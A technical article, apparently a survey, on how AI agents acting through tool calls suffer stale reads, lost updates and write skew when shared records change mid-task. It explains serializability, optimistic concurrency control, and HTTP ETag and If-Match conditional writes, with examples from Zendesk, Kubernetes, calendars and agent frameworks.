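# Concurrency and shared state missing from synthetic tool environments for AI agents

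## How a record can change while an agent is working on it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop. It reads something, reasons about it, acts, and starts again with the result. It acts through tool calls, in which the model writes the name of a function and its arguments, ordinary software runs the function, and the answer comes back to the model as text. Many tools do little more than send requests to an API endpoint, an address at which an online service accepts one kind of request, such as "return ticket 35436" or "replace these fields of ticket 35436". The records behind the endpoint are the service's state, and they persist from one request to the next.

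Records are shared state if more than one person, program or agent can change them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish an agent from its environment by who can write to each. Only the agent can directly change its reasoning and its context (the text the model receives at each step). Files, databases and mailboxes that others can write to belong to the environment.

Developers train agents to use tools largely in synthetic environments, which imitate systems such as a mail service, a shop or a ticket desk so that a model can attempt tasks repeatedly without touching real customers' data. A program called a verifier scores each attempt, usually by inspecting the final state. The score is the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. These environments are typically single-writer, meaning that only the agent changes anything in them. Real ticket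 desks, calendars, databases and computing clusters have many writers, so a record can change after an agent reads it and before the agent writes it back.

### A ticket, a colleague and two minutes

A support ticket is a convenient example because it is a small record that many people edit. The customer-support software company Zendesk represents a ticket as several dozen named fields, including a status, a priority, an assignee, a list of tags and the time of the last update. When a program sets the tags in the ordinary way, the new list replaces the entire old one.

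Suppose an agent handles complaints about double charges. It reads a ticket, spends two minutes comparing the complaint with the refund policy, and writes the ticket back with one more tag. Before it writes the ticket back, a colleague on the phone with the customer grows suspicious and flags the case.

| Time | Event | Tags in the service | Tags in the agent's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The agent reads the ticket | billing, refund | billing, refund |
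| 14:01:10 | A colleague adds "fraud-review" | billing, refund, fraud-review | billing, refund |
| 14:02:00 | The agent writes its list with "approved" added | billing, refund, approved | billing, refund, approved |

The fraud flag is gone, and neither party got an error message. The agent's context matches the service again at the end, so someone who read only the agent's log would find nothing wrong. Zendesk's *Creating and updating tickets* warns developers about the same sequence, using two programs that each append a colour to a ticket's tags. A client can request that Zendesk reject a write based on an older copy, but the agent in our example did not do so.

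The colleague's edit is an outside change, meaning a change to the state during the task that the agent did not make. It is also a silent change, because nobody told the agent about it and only another read would have revealed it. The check-use gap is the two minutes between the read and the write that depended on it. From 14:01:10 onwards, the agent was working from a stale read, a value in its context that no longer matched the service. This can cause errors other than a lost tag. For example, the agent could also have paid a refund for a reason that no longer applied.

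The order of events matters, because if the colleague had added the flag at 13:59, the agent would have read it. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) builds test environments in which a clinic appointment moves or an insurance limit changes mid-task, and it makes the change only after the application has given the agent the old value.

### Who else can write

Most of the things that can change a support ticket while an agent is working on it are not colleagues. Zendesk's help page for the error "Ticket not saved" lists the common causes of colliding updates: another support worker, an outside service calling the API, an installed app, an automation, a call recording that arrives when a phone call ends, a chat transcript, and a side conversation. Zendesk describes an occasional collision as normal in an active account.

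Some automated processes change records on a schedule. According to Zendesk's *Create an automation to send alerts when a ticket needs a reply*, automations run once an hour, so a ticket that meets an automation's conditions at 2:15 waits until the 3:00 run. Other processes respond to the agent's own changes. Whenever anyone creates or updates a ticket, Zendesk runs the account's business rules against it, and those rules can change the ticket again. An agent that successfully sets a ticket's status may therefore have outdated information moments later, because a rule has changed the priority or the assignee.

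Records also change during a task outside ticket desks. *SWE-Touch* (2026) presents a benchmark in which users edit the codebase while a coding agent is repairing it, and found no earlier coding benchmark that tested this. Other agents can also make the changes. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent reads a file of helper functions and starts writing code that calls one of them, while a second agent renames that function as part of a cleanup. Each does its own job correctly, but the program no longer runs. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) records a similar case with tickets, in which a reporting agent writes a ticket twice, and a triage agent reads the first version and passes on a decision based on it.

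The last writer on the list is the agent itself, through its earlier calls. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies tool calls that take effect even though the agent receives a timeout or an error. An agent that retries without checking whether the first call worked may repeat the action. This could easily happen with Zendesk's option for creating tickets in the background. The service answers "accepted" at once and queues the work, so a client that looks for the new ticket may not find it for a while.

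Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, distinguish harmless repeated requests from harmful ones. Setting a field to the same value twice changes nothing, while sending a "create" request twice makes two records. But repeating a request to set a field is harmless only while the agent is working alone. If a delayed request arrives after a colleague has corrected the field, it undoes the correction. This is not strictly an outside change, since the agent made the request, but the record still changes when the agent does not expect it.

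### Why agents are more exposed than ordinary programs

Programmers have dealt with all of these writers in ordinary programs for decades. The problem is worse for agents for two reasons, memory and time.

A conventional program that edits a record reads the value, computes, writes, and discards what it read, but an agent keeps what it read in its context. Lyu and colleagues describe the context as append-only, meaning that each step adds text at the end and leaves the earlier text unchanged, partly because the software that runs the model can then reuse its earlier computation. An agent that once read the value v0 still has v0 in its context at every later step, even after the record has changed to v1. It learns of the change only if it reads the record again or if the surrounding software inserts a message about it.

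Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, turn this into a definition. Let *oᵢ* be what the agent saw when it read a resource *R* at step *i*, and let *Cⱼ* be its context at a later step *j*. Then

stale(*oᵢ*, *j*) ⇔ *oᵢ* ∈ *Cⱼ* and *oᵢ* ≠ read*ⱼ*(*R*)

An observation can stay in the agent's context after the record has changed, so that a new read would return something else. In the paper's example, a coding agent that maintains a small shop reads in a configuration file that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no, which would have been right when it opened the file.

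The other reason is the time that reasoning and tool calls take. Yang and colleagues put a model's reasoning at seconds to minutes and a tool's execution at milliseconds. Measurements only partly support this. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the model accounted for 71–98% of total running time across its benchmarks, but *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that tools took 54–73% of the time for agents that mostly run code. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), simple tools for reading and editing files took under half a second, while shell commands averaged four to six seconds. Either kind of delay lengthens the check-use gap, since a colleague can edit the ticket while the model reasons or while a test suite runs.

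The gap often covers more than one round of the loop. An agent may read a customer's record, look up a policy, search old correspondence and draft a reply before it writes to the record. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that whole agent requests took from seconds to several hours. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) adds the pauses while an agent waits for human approval. While a refund waits for a manager's approval, the refund limit may fall, or another worker may issue the refund.

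People can also leave long gaps between reading a record and acting on it, as when a support worker leaves a ticket open over lunch, but a person at the screen may see the page change. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that human users easily notice an advertisement sliding over the button they wanted, whereas an agent operating a web browser keeps planning from the page as it was. Browsers also give outside clients, such as the agent, no standard way to freeze a page while they decide what to do.

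### How likely a change is

A simple model puts numbers on the exposure. Suppose that edits to a record arrive at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The waiting time *T* until the next edit then has the density *λe*^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the rate, and integrating the density from zero to the length of the gap gives

P(change in the gap) = 1 − exp(−rate × gap)

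Cho and Garcia-Molina derived this formula in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* for a search engine's stored copies of web pages, which go out of date the same way an agent's context does.

If a ticket is edited every 20 minutes on average, an agent with a two-minute gap between reading and writing has a rate × gap of 2/20 = 0.1, which gives about a 9.5% chance that the ticket changes before it writes. For a program with a gap of 0.2 seconds, the chance is about 0.02%. Over 200 such tickets a day, the agent would encounter roughly 19 changes a day. The program would encounter one a month, which is rare enough for a careless programmer never to notice the fault.

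A ticket edited every 20 minutes is a busy one. If a ticket is edited once a day, the chance that it changes during the two-minute gap is only 0.14%. But agents tend to rely on many records at once. Lyu and colleagues observe that they search entire code repositories and list everything in a cluster where a program would fetch one item. If a decision depends on ten records that each change independently every 20 minutes on average, the chance that at least one changes within two minutes is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. A single record edited at that rate has a 78% chance of changing during a half-hour wait for approval.

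The formula counts every change, including those that don't affect the task and those that somebody reverses before the agent writes. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) allows for reversals in its model of the facts in an agent's long-term memory. If a value is as likely to change back as it was to change, the probability that the memory is wrong levels off at one half instead of approaching one. Over a two-minute gap, allowing for reversals lowers the probability only from 9.5% to 9.1%.

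The assumption that changes are independent is the weaker part of the model. Cho and Garcia-Molina checked the formula against 270 websites over four months and found that it fit well, but *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance* cites a later, larger survey in which most web pages changed during American working hours, Monday to Friday. *Managing Periodically Updated Data in Relational Databases* tested a constant-rate model on 580 intervals between arrivals in a database and rejected it because the arrivals came in tight clusters, sometimes three within four seconds. The daily rhythm does not fully explain this uneven timing, since *On the origin of burstiness in human behavior* (2016) found that Wikipedia editors work in bursts regardless of the time of day.

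The same average edit rate can produce very different risks, depending on when the edits happen. If all the edits to the busy ticket fall within an eight-hour working day, the rate during those hours triples and the risk of an edit during a two-minute gap rises to 26%, while at night it is zero. An agent that works round the clock would then face an average risk of 8.6%, slightly lower than the formula predicts, but one that works only when people do would face the full 26%. During an incident averaging one edit a minute, the risk is 86%. Agents probably work during busy periods more often than chance would predict, because the angry customer message that triggers the agent also brings a colleague to the ticket. Automations that run on the hour break the assumption in another way, since a gap from 10:05 to 10:07 never includes a run and a gap from 10:59 to 11:01 always does.

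### Changes of other kinds

Several other troubles resemble an outside change and call for a different response.

A tool failure is a fault in the connection or the service, such as a timeout, and waiting or retrying may be the right response. After an outside change, the tools still work, so retrying doesn't help. Agents sometimes confuse the two. *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which circumstances change during a task, describes an agent that mistook a new regulatory restriction for a technical fault and tried to recover from the wrong problem.

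An API redesign can rename or remove functions without changing the data. Models struggle with this too, and *Experience Rot* (2026) cites work in which they write code that calls functions libraries have since deprecated. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) reshuffles tool names during a task and counts how often agents keep using commands that are no longer valid. The service can reject such a call, but in the ticket example the agent's request was valid in every detail, and the service carried it out.

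Finally, the user may change the request. *EgoUseBench* (2026) varies how many times the user updates the instructions during a task. The agent receives each update as a further request, so it does not have to look for the change. Kadu and colleagues keep the user's request fixed and alter only the application's records. In their insurance task, the correct payment is the claim minus the deductible, up to the policy's current limit. For a $900 claim with a $100 deductible, the correct payment falls from $800 to $600 if the limit drops from $1,000 to $600.

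## Lost updates, outdated decisions and rules that span records

In the ticket example, the agent made two errors with one write. It erased a colleague's fraud flag, and it approved a refund on a case the colleague had just marked as suspicious. If Zendesk had merged the two lists of tags, the flag would have survived but the refund would still have gone through, so the two errors need separate names.

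Database researchers defined such errors for transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that belong together, like the two halves of a bank transfer. In *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995) write the steps of several transactions as one history, in the order they happened. In their shorthand, r1[x] means transaction 1 reads item x, and w2[x] means transaction 2 writes it. For an agent, the natural transaction is the whole task, from the first read to the last write.

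### Lost updates

A lost update follows the pattern r1[x] … w2[x] … w1[x]. Writer 1 reads an item, writer 2 changes it, and writer 1 then writes a new value calculated from the old one. In Berenson and colleagues' example, one writer adds 30 to a number and the other adds 20 to the same number.

| Step | Writer 1 | Writer 2 | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | | Reads 100 | 100 |
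| 3 | | Adds 20 and writes 120 | 120 |
| 4 | Adds 30 and writes 130 | | 130 |

The total should be 150, whichever writer goes first. Writer 2's addition has vanished, although the database confirmed it.

Whether two edits collide depends on how much each write replaces. Yang and colleagues describe two coding agents working on the same file. One speeds up a function, and the other fixes a bug in a different function. Each writes back the whole file, so the later write erases the earlier bug fix. If each agent had replaced only its own function, both edits would have survived.

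### Outdated decisions

An outdated decision follows the pattern r1[x] … w2[x] … w1[y]. The agent reads one item, someone else changes it, and the agent then writes to a different item based on the old value. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, constructs an example from travel booking.

| Step | Flight agent | User, through another agent | Trip date | Flight |
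|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the trip date | | 14 June | None |
| 2 | | Moves the trip | 21 June | None |
| 3 | Books a flight for 14 June | | 21 June | 14 June |

Nobody's edit has disappeared, so a search for missing edits would find nothing. The trip record and the booking just contradict each other.

The error also requires that the new value would have led to a different decision. Often it would not have, so an agent can act on a stale read and still do the right thing. Khan gave models the same context twice, once with the old value and once with the new. In a ticket-sorting task, the chosen priority changed in 150 of 200 cases. Khan also examined agents that had read a shared field before anyone filled it in, and used a language model to compare their outputs. A document reviewer reached a different decision in all 43 cases, while an editor writing a definition from scratch did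 so in none of 100.

### Write skew

Some rules cover several records. A bank may let one of a couple's accounts go negative as long as their combined balance does not. In write skew, two transactions read the same records and each changes a different one. Each change is valid given what its transaction read, but together they break the rule. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) gives the history r1[x] r1[y] r2[x] r2[y] w1[x] w2[y], where r1[x] means that transaction 1 reads x and w1[x] means that it writes x.

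*Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) gives the example of a hospital rota that always needs at least one doctor on call. A request to take a doctor off call goes through only if the rota shows at least two doctors on call.

| Step | Request for Alice | Request for Bob | On call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the rota and finds two doctors | | Alice, Bob |
| 2 | | Reads the rota and finds two doctors | Alice, Bob |
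| 3 | Takes Alice off call | | Bob |
| 4 | | Takes Bob off call | Nobody |

If the requests had run one after the other, the second would have found only one doctor and stopped. In write skew, both decisions are outdated because each write changes something the other writer relied on.

Concurrent transactions can break a rule even when each one only adds a new record. Berenson and colleagues describe a set of job tasks that may not exceed eight hours in total. Two transactions each find seven hours booked, and each adds a one-hour task, which brings the total to nine. An agent that books meetings or commits budget could easily break a limit this way, because most of its writes create records.

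### Serializability

A history is serializable if its result matches what the same transactions would have produced if run one at a time in some order. In the ticket example, if the agent had gone first, the ticket would have ended up with both "approved" and "fraud-review". If the colleague had gone first, the agent would have read the flag and presumably held the refund. The actual ticket is approved and has no flag, which matches neither order, so the history is not serializable.

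Ports and Grittner explain that programmers want serializability because, if each transaction does the right thing when it runs alone, any serializable mix of them does too.

One can test a history by drawing arrows between transactions. Whenever two transactions access the same item and at least one of the accesses is a write, an arrow goes from the transaction with the earlier access to the other. Each arrow means that the first transaction must come before the second in the serial order, so if the arrows form a loop, no order satisfies them all. The test is slightly stricter than the definition, since a history with a loop can still end in an acceptable state. The lost update makes a loop because writer 1 read the number before writer 2 changed it, and writer 2 changed it before writer 1 did. The rota makes a loop too, because each request read the other doctor's entry before the other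 request changed it.

The flight booking passes the test because it produces only one arrow, from the flight agent to the user. The result is the same as if the agent had booked the flight and the user had moved the trip afterwards. But if the user's agent had looked for existing bookings before moving the trip and found none, that read would have added an arrow in the opposite direction, creating a loop.

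Even a transaction that only reads can complete a cycle of dependencies, which makes the history non-serializable. In an accounting example from Ports and Grittner, one program reads the current batch number and prepares a receipt. A second program closes the batch, a third reports the closed batch's total, and the first then adds its receipt to that batch. The history would be serializable without the report, but the reported total omits the late receipt.

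Serializability is too weak a standard for some agent actions, because it can allow a write that would have been valid only at an earlier time. For payments and bookings, the values behind the decision should still hold at the moment of the write. A refund, for example, should be within the limit when the agent pays it.

A serializable database does not protect an agent by itself. Serializability covers the reads and writes inside one database transaction, but an agent's read and its later write usually reach the service as separate requests, each with its own transaction. Many databases also run at weaker settings, and PostgreSQL's default allows lost updates. Snapshot isolation, a stronger setting, lets each transaction read from a frozen copy of the data and rejects a write to any item that another transaction has changed in the meantime. This prevents lost updates but not write skew.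 Before version 9.1, PostgreSQL provided only snapshot isolation when users requested serializability.

### Two agents and a canary

Lyu and colleagues recorded a case of write skew between two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of machines. A deployment is a record that specifies which image (a packaged program) to run and in how many copies. A faulty rollout had left three deployments, geo, profile and reservation, on a bad image. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the correct image. Agent B had to prepare a canary release of geo by copying geo's current image into a new deployment, which would later take a small share of live traffic.

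| Seconds | Step | Image in geo | Image in the canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 | A lists the deployments and finds three to repair | Bad | No canary yet |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's image | Bad | No canary yet |
| 6.1 | B creates the canary with the image it read | Bad | Bad |
| 8.2 | A repairs geo and the other two | Good | Bad |

Both agents reported success. If A had run first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had run first, A would have found the canary as a fourth deployment to repair. Either way the canary would have ended on the good image, so no serial order gives the actual result.

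The arrows form a loop, as they do for the rota, because B read geo's image before A changed it and A listed the deployments before B added one. A listing counts as a read of every record that matches it, including records that do not exist yet. Ports and Grittner draw an arrow whenever a transaction inserts a record into a range that another transaction has already scanned. The canary started with zero running copies, so no alarm would have gone off until the release sent customers to it.

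Lyu and colleagues conclude that neither agent reasoned badly and that a stronger model would have done the same. That seems too generous to agent A. Its task was to find every affected deployment, but when its closing check listed the new canary, the agent decided that the canary was not part of the incident. A more careful agent might have caught the error at that point. The case is also weak evidence of how often such errors happen, because the researchers took A's task from an existing benchmark and wrote B's task to collide with it.

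### Why separate things to write are not enough

A common way to keep parallel agents apart is to have each one write to different things. Lyu and colleagues cite the coding agent Claude Code, whose team feature prompts agents to work on separate sets of files. But agents A and B had already divided their writes this way, since A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one. The two rota requests also changed different entries.

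Giving each agent a separate area to write in prevents lost updates, because those require two writes to the same item. It doesn't prevent outdated decisions or violations of rules that span records, which happen when an agent relies on values that have changed since it read them. To prevent those, a developer would also have to stop each agent from changing anything another agent reads, which is hardly possible when an agent's job is to inspect the whole cluster.

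Giving each agent a separate copy leaves a similar gap. Coding agents often work in their own copies of a repository, and version-control software later merges the copies by comparing lines of text. In the renamed-function example from the previous section, one agent edits the helper file and the other edits the main program. The merge finds no conflicting lines, but the program is still broken.

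Finding every dangerous combination in advance is difficult even for conventional software, because developers must check each transaction against every other that might run at the same time. Ports and Grittner report that this analysis was not feasible for the Wisconsin court system, which had hundreds of database tables and more than 20 programmers writing new queries. The analysis is even harder with agents, because they decide what to read and write as they go.

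### A silent loss in deer-flow

Silent losses also occur in released agent software. ByteDance's agent application DeerFlow runs on LangGraph, a framework in which the steps of an agent program share a set of named fields. According to DeerFlow's *thread state* documentation, a field can have a reducer, a function that combines the old value with the new one. Without a reducer, the new value replaces the old. The list of output files has a reducer that ignores empty updates, but the documentation shows none for the to-do list.

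A bug report from May 2026 describes a to-do list that is visible while the agent works but disappears when the run ends. The project's own test traces the loss to a later step that returns an empty value for the list. Khan reproduced the fault with two to-do items, which disappeared without a reducer but survived with the one the project wrote as a fix. The fix then conflicted with a LangChain component that declares the same field with a different type, and undoing the fix brings the loss back.

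Khan's reproduction used scripted steps and no language model, so it shows how lists can be lost but not how often users lose them. A GitHub search found 34 outside repositories that mention the error LangGraph raises when two parallel steps write the same field. Such a search can't count silent losses, because they raise no error.

The deer-flow bug is a lost update only in a loose sense, because the later step wrote an empty value rather than writing from an older copy. A reducer fixes this, but guaranteeing serializability would not, because the list would disappear even if nothing ever ran in parallel.

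Another of Khan's tests fits the strict definition better. It used Letta, a system in which several agents can share a block of memory. Khan had four agents read a shared plan at the same time and each append a step. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared without an error, which is the number we would expect if all four agents started from the same copy each time and only the last write survived.

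### How many multi-agent failures are concurrency errors?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures researchers blame on poor coordination or communication are really concurrency errors, which come from interleaved reads and writes. They support this with four scenarios and failure rates.

Two of the scenarios match the definitions exactly. The two agents editing one file produce a lost update. An agent makes an outdated decision when it writes client code from a configuration file while another agent changes that file.

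The other two scenarios involve messages. In one, an agent announces a plan, a second agent sends a correction, and a third starts work before the correction reaches it. In the other, an agent in a game world acts on a message about something that another agent has since changed. Yang and colleagues count a mailbox as shared state, so they class both scenarios as outdated decisions. This doesn't help much with the late correction, because the third agent can reread its mailbox and find nothing new while the correction is still on its way. The agents needed an agreement that none of them would start until all had had a chance to object.

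The failure rates fit less well. They come from *Silo-Bench* (2026), which gives each agent part of a problem's data, and from MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures by Cemri and colleagues (2025).

| Failure | Share of failures | Cause according to Yang and colleagues | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature submission (*Silo-Bench*) | 37.2% | No barrier to make agents wait for one another | The agent answers before it has all the data |
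| Consensus failure (*Silo-Bench*) | 29.9% | Conflicting states at the same time | Agents submit different answers |
| Inter-agent misalignment (MAST) | 36.9% | Stale reads and inconsistent state | Mostly poor communication or agents straying from the task |

*Silo-Bench* documents one agent that submitted its answer prematurely, after contacting only 28 of its 100 peers. The agent had contacted too few peers, but nothing it had read was out of date. A barrier, which is a concurrency tool, would still have helped. In the consensus failures, a single dissenting agent could spoil a nearly unanimous answer. Yang and colleagues limit their claim to systems with shared, changeable state. *Silo-Bench* looks much more like a system with separate inputs, which they say may suffer more from weak reasoning or communication.

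*LumiMAS* (2025) lists five failures under MAST's misalignment category: conversation resets, straying from the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own reasoning. None of these is defined as a stale read. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to its own agents and put misalignment at 32.3%. Withholding information and ignoring input, the two failures most likely to conceal a stale read, accounted for only 2.7 percentage points of that. *ToMAS* (2026) attributes misalignment to agents failing to track what other agents know, intend and are responsible for, and adds that agents often fail to combine what they know even after exchanging messages successfully.

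Khan searched the MAST data for stale reads with a program that detects writes based on outdated values. It found none in 600 recorded runs, which puts the rate below 0.61% with 95% confidence. Few of those runs had agents that read and then wrote shared state. The result is strong evidence against treating the 36.9% as stale reads, though Khan could convert only 48% of the 1,242 published runs into reads and writes, and the rest could differ. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the systems behind MAST shared a workspace, so conflicts between their agents were possible.

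Experiments that change how agents share their work support the position better than these rates do. Yang and colleagues cite CAID, a coding system by Geng and Neubig. Its agents scored 55.5% when they shared one workspace and 63.3% when each worked in its own copy and the system checked the results at the merge. A single agent scored 57.2%, higher than the team in a shared workspace. Some of the gain from separate copies may come from the merge checks, which can also catch ordinary coding mistakes.

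## Version numbers, ETags and conditional writes

A service can prevent many lost updates by rejecting writes from anyone whose copy is out of date. It gives each record a version token, a number or string that changes whenever the record changes. In a conditional write, the writer sends back the token it received with the record, and the service applies the write only if the record still has that token.

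### Optimistic concurrency control

The idea comes from databases. Most used locks to keep transactions apart when Kung and Robinson (1981) proposed an alternative in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*. A lock makes other transactions wait while one transaction uses an item. Kung and Robinson pointed out that locking adds overhead every time, even when no other transaction needs the item. If two processes repeatedly pick one of *n* items at random, they need a lock at most about once in *n* transactions.

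Their method lets every transaction work without locks and looks for conflicts at the end. They called it optimistic because its efficiency depends on conflicts being rare. A transaction has up to three phases:

1. In the read phase, it reads whatever it needs and makes its changes on private copies.
2. In the validation phase, the database checks whether other transactions have changed anything that this one read.
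3. In the write phase, the database makes the private copies public. This phase happens only if validation succeeds.

If validation fails, the database discards the copies and the transaction starts again. To state the check exactly, number the transactions in the order they commit. Suppose transaction *T* starts reading after number *s* has committed and finishes after number *f* has. In the simplest version, *T* passes if

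writes(*k*) ∩ reads(*T*) = ∅ for every *k* from *s* + 1 to *f*

That is, none of the transactions that committed in the meantime wrote an item that *T* read. The database runs the last part of this check and the write phase as one indivisible step, so nothing can change between them.

Under this rule, the refund agent from the ticket example would have failed validation because the colleague changed the ticket after the agent read it. It would also have failed if someone had edited the refund policy after the agent read it.

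Kung and Robinson estimated that two simultaneous insertions into a large database index would collide less than 0.07% of the time. If an agent spends two minutes on a busy ticket, the formula in the first section gives a 9.5% chance that the ticket changes in that time. A transaction that reads for long enough also fails validation automatically, because the database can store only a limited number of lists of recent changes. Kung and Robinson assumed that such transactions would be very rare, but an agent's task can easily last that long.

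### The same check over HTTP

Programs reach most web services through HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages. A GET request reads a record, a PUT request replaces it, and a PATCH request changes only the specified parts. In a message to the working group on web editing, Goland (1998) wrote that a client is wrong to assume a record stays the same between its GET and its PUT. In *Editing the Web*, Nielsen and LaLiberte (1999) showed how to detect such changes with existing HTTP features.

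*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) is the current standard. Its version token is the ETag, a short string that the server sends with the record. The string might be an internal revision number or a hash of the content, and the client handles both the same way. To make a write conditional, the client copies the ETag into the If-Match header. Because the client supplies the old token, the server has to store only the current version of each record, and the check is no harder after a two-minute gap between read and write than after a two-millisecond one.

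Suppose an agent has to move a budget review from 10:00 to 11:00 because its user has another meeting at 10:00. It reads the event, sees that the review is in Room 4, and checks that Room 4 is free at 11:00. Meanwhile the organiser moves the review to Room 9.

| Time | Request | If-Match | Answer | Event afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | Agent: GET | | 200 OK, ETag "v7" | 10:00, Room 4 |
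| 9:00:20 | Organiser: GET | | 200 OK, ETag "v7" | 10:00, Room 4 |
| 9:00:40 | Organiser: PUT with Room 9 | "v7" | 200 OK, ETag "v8" | 10:00, Room 9 |
| 9:01:30 | Agent: PUT with 11:00, Room 4 | "v7" | 412 Precondition Failed | 10:00, Room 9 |
| 9:01:32 | Agent: GET | | 200 OK, ETag "v8" | 10:00, Room 9 |
| 9:01:45 | Agent: PUT with 11:00, Room 9, after checking that Room 9 is free | "v8" | 200 OK, ETag "v9" | 11:00, Room 9 |

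In simplified form, the agent's rejected write looks like this:

```
PUT /events/budget-review
If-Match: "v7"

{"title": "Budget review", "start": "11:00", "room": "Room 4"}
```

The service compares "v7" with the current tag, "v8", and rejects the write because they differ. Without the If-Match line, it would have accepted the write and put the meeting back in Room 4, and the organiser would not have known.

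ETags can be strong or weak. A strong tag changes whenever the data does, while a weak tag, which starts with W/, may stay the same through small changes. Weak tags are good enough for deciding whether to reuse a cached web page. For If-Match, however, Fielding and colleagues require servers to use strong comparison, in which a weak tag matches nothing, not even an identical weak tag. If a service issues only weak tags, a client that sends one back in If-Match will get a 412 every time, even if its copy is current.

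Some services provide only the time of the last change, which a client can send in the If-Unmodified-Since header. HTTP dates are precise only to the second, so when two edits happen within the same second, the later one can go unnoticed.

When an agent creates a record with PUT, the header `If-None-Match: *` tells the server to accept the request only if nothing exists at that address yet. This prevents two agents from creating the same record twice at one address, but they can still exceed a budget together by each adding a different record.

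### What the status codes mean

An HTTP server reports the outcome of a request with a three-digit status code. Three of them matter here.

| Code | Meaning | What the client should do |
|---|---|---|
| 412 Precondition Failed | The condition in the request is false | Read the record again |
| 409 Conflict | The request conflicts with the record's current state | Read the explanation, which the server should include, and resolve the conflict |
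| 428 Precondition Required | The service accepts only conditional writes, and this one had no condition | Read the record again and send a conditional write |

*Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) added status code 428 so that servers could require conditional writes. A client that gets a 428 after two minutes of work should be as careful as after a 412, because the record may have changed in that time. Servers don't have to use the code, so a client that has never seen a 428 can't conclude that its writes are safe.

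A server may not honour If-Match. The standard says that a server must evaluate the condition, but Thomson (2025), answering a Microsoft engineer's question to the HTTP working group, agreed that this binds only servers that choose to support If-Match. Strauss added in the same discussion that some servers produce no ETag for a record. A server that ignores the header carries out the write and reports success, so the client wrongly believes that the server checked its copy. A developer can check whether a server ignores the header by sending a write with a deliberately wrong tag to a test record.

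A 412 can also result from the agent's own earlier write. If the agent's PUT succeeds but the response is lost, the tag has changed, and a retry with the old tag fails. Fielding and colleagues therefore allow a server to report success if the requested change already appears to be in place. They warn that this is risky when several clients make similar changes. Suppose two agents each read a counter at 4 and try to raise it by one. The first writes 5. The second also sends 5, and the server reports success because the counter is already at 5, although it should now be at 6.

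### One tag covers one record

If-Match checks less than the validation Kung and Robinson described, which covers everything a transaction has read. An ETag covers only the record the client is writing. Suppose someone books Room 9 for 11:00 just after the agent has found it free. The booking doesn't change the budget review, so the tag is still "v8", the agent's write succeeds, and two meetings end up in the same room. Even a correct ETag check on the event doesn't detect this kind of outdated decision.

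Whether a tag check catches a conflict therefore depends on how the service divides its data into records. If the hospital rota from the previous section is a single record, the second request to take a doctor off call fails because the first changed the rota's tag. If each doctor has a separate record, both requests succeed and nobody is on call.

Fielding and colleagues mention WebDAV, a set of HTTP extensions for remote editing that lets one request depend on the state of several resources. Jurkovic (2026) notes that ordinary ETags provide no conditional update across different addresses, and proposes a standard called Agentic State Transfer for a single object that appears at several addresses. It would help little with a meeting and a room booking, which are separate objects.

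### What services require

Real services differ in where they put the token, which code they return, and whether a client may leave the check out.

Google's *Get specific versions of resources* explains that every event in Google Calendar has an etag field that changes with each edit. A client *can* send the etag in an If-Match header when it writes, so checking for intervening edits is optional. Akamai's *Concurrency control* describes the same arrangement for an Akamai API.

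Every Kubernetes object has a resourceVersion field. BestHub describes a user who changed the image in an Advanced StatefulSet, sent the update without this field, and got an error. The same file worked with the command-line tool's "apply" command. An Advanced StatefulSet is an add-on type, and Kubernetes may treat its built-in types differently.

Salesforce's Open Commerce API, which programs use to run online shops, has two levels of checking. According to Salesforce's *OCAPI Optimistic Locking*, the inner level is always on and stops simultaneous threads on the server from overwriting each other, while the outer level is optional. The inner level seems to cover only work that overlaps on the server, so an agent that read a record two minutes ago, in an earlier request that has finished, needs the outer level too.

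| Service | Is the check compulsory? | If the client sends no token | If the token is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Calendar | No | The write goes ahead unchecked | 412 |
| Akamai | No | The write goes ahead unchecked | 412 |
| Kubernetes | For at least some types | Rejected, in the case BestHub describes | Conflict error |
| Salesforce | Only the inner check | Only the inner check runs | 409 |

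fulfillmenttools, which processes shop orders, tells clients in its *Update Guarantees* to send a version number in the request, even for partial updates, and doesn't use ETag and If-Match for this. Dotykacka requires If-Match on some of the endpoints described in its *ETags*. Gmail appears to offer nothing comparable for messages. In a guide for the email company Nylas, Muhammad found no etag field or If-Match behaviour in Gmail's documentation.

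Infusionsoft's API design guideline says a service should accept a request with no If-Match header and let the last write win, which is the usual default. A service with stricter needs may reject the request with a 400 (Bad Request). Many services will therefore return no errors to an agent that sends no version tokens, even when it erases someone's work.

### Partial updates

PUT replaces the whole record, so it can undo changes to fields the agent never meant to change. PATCH overwrites only the fields it names. In the calendar example, a PATCH that contained only the new start time would have left the meeting in Room 9.

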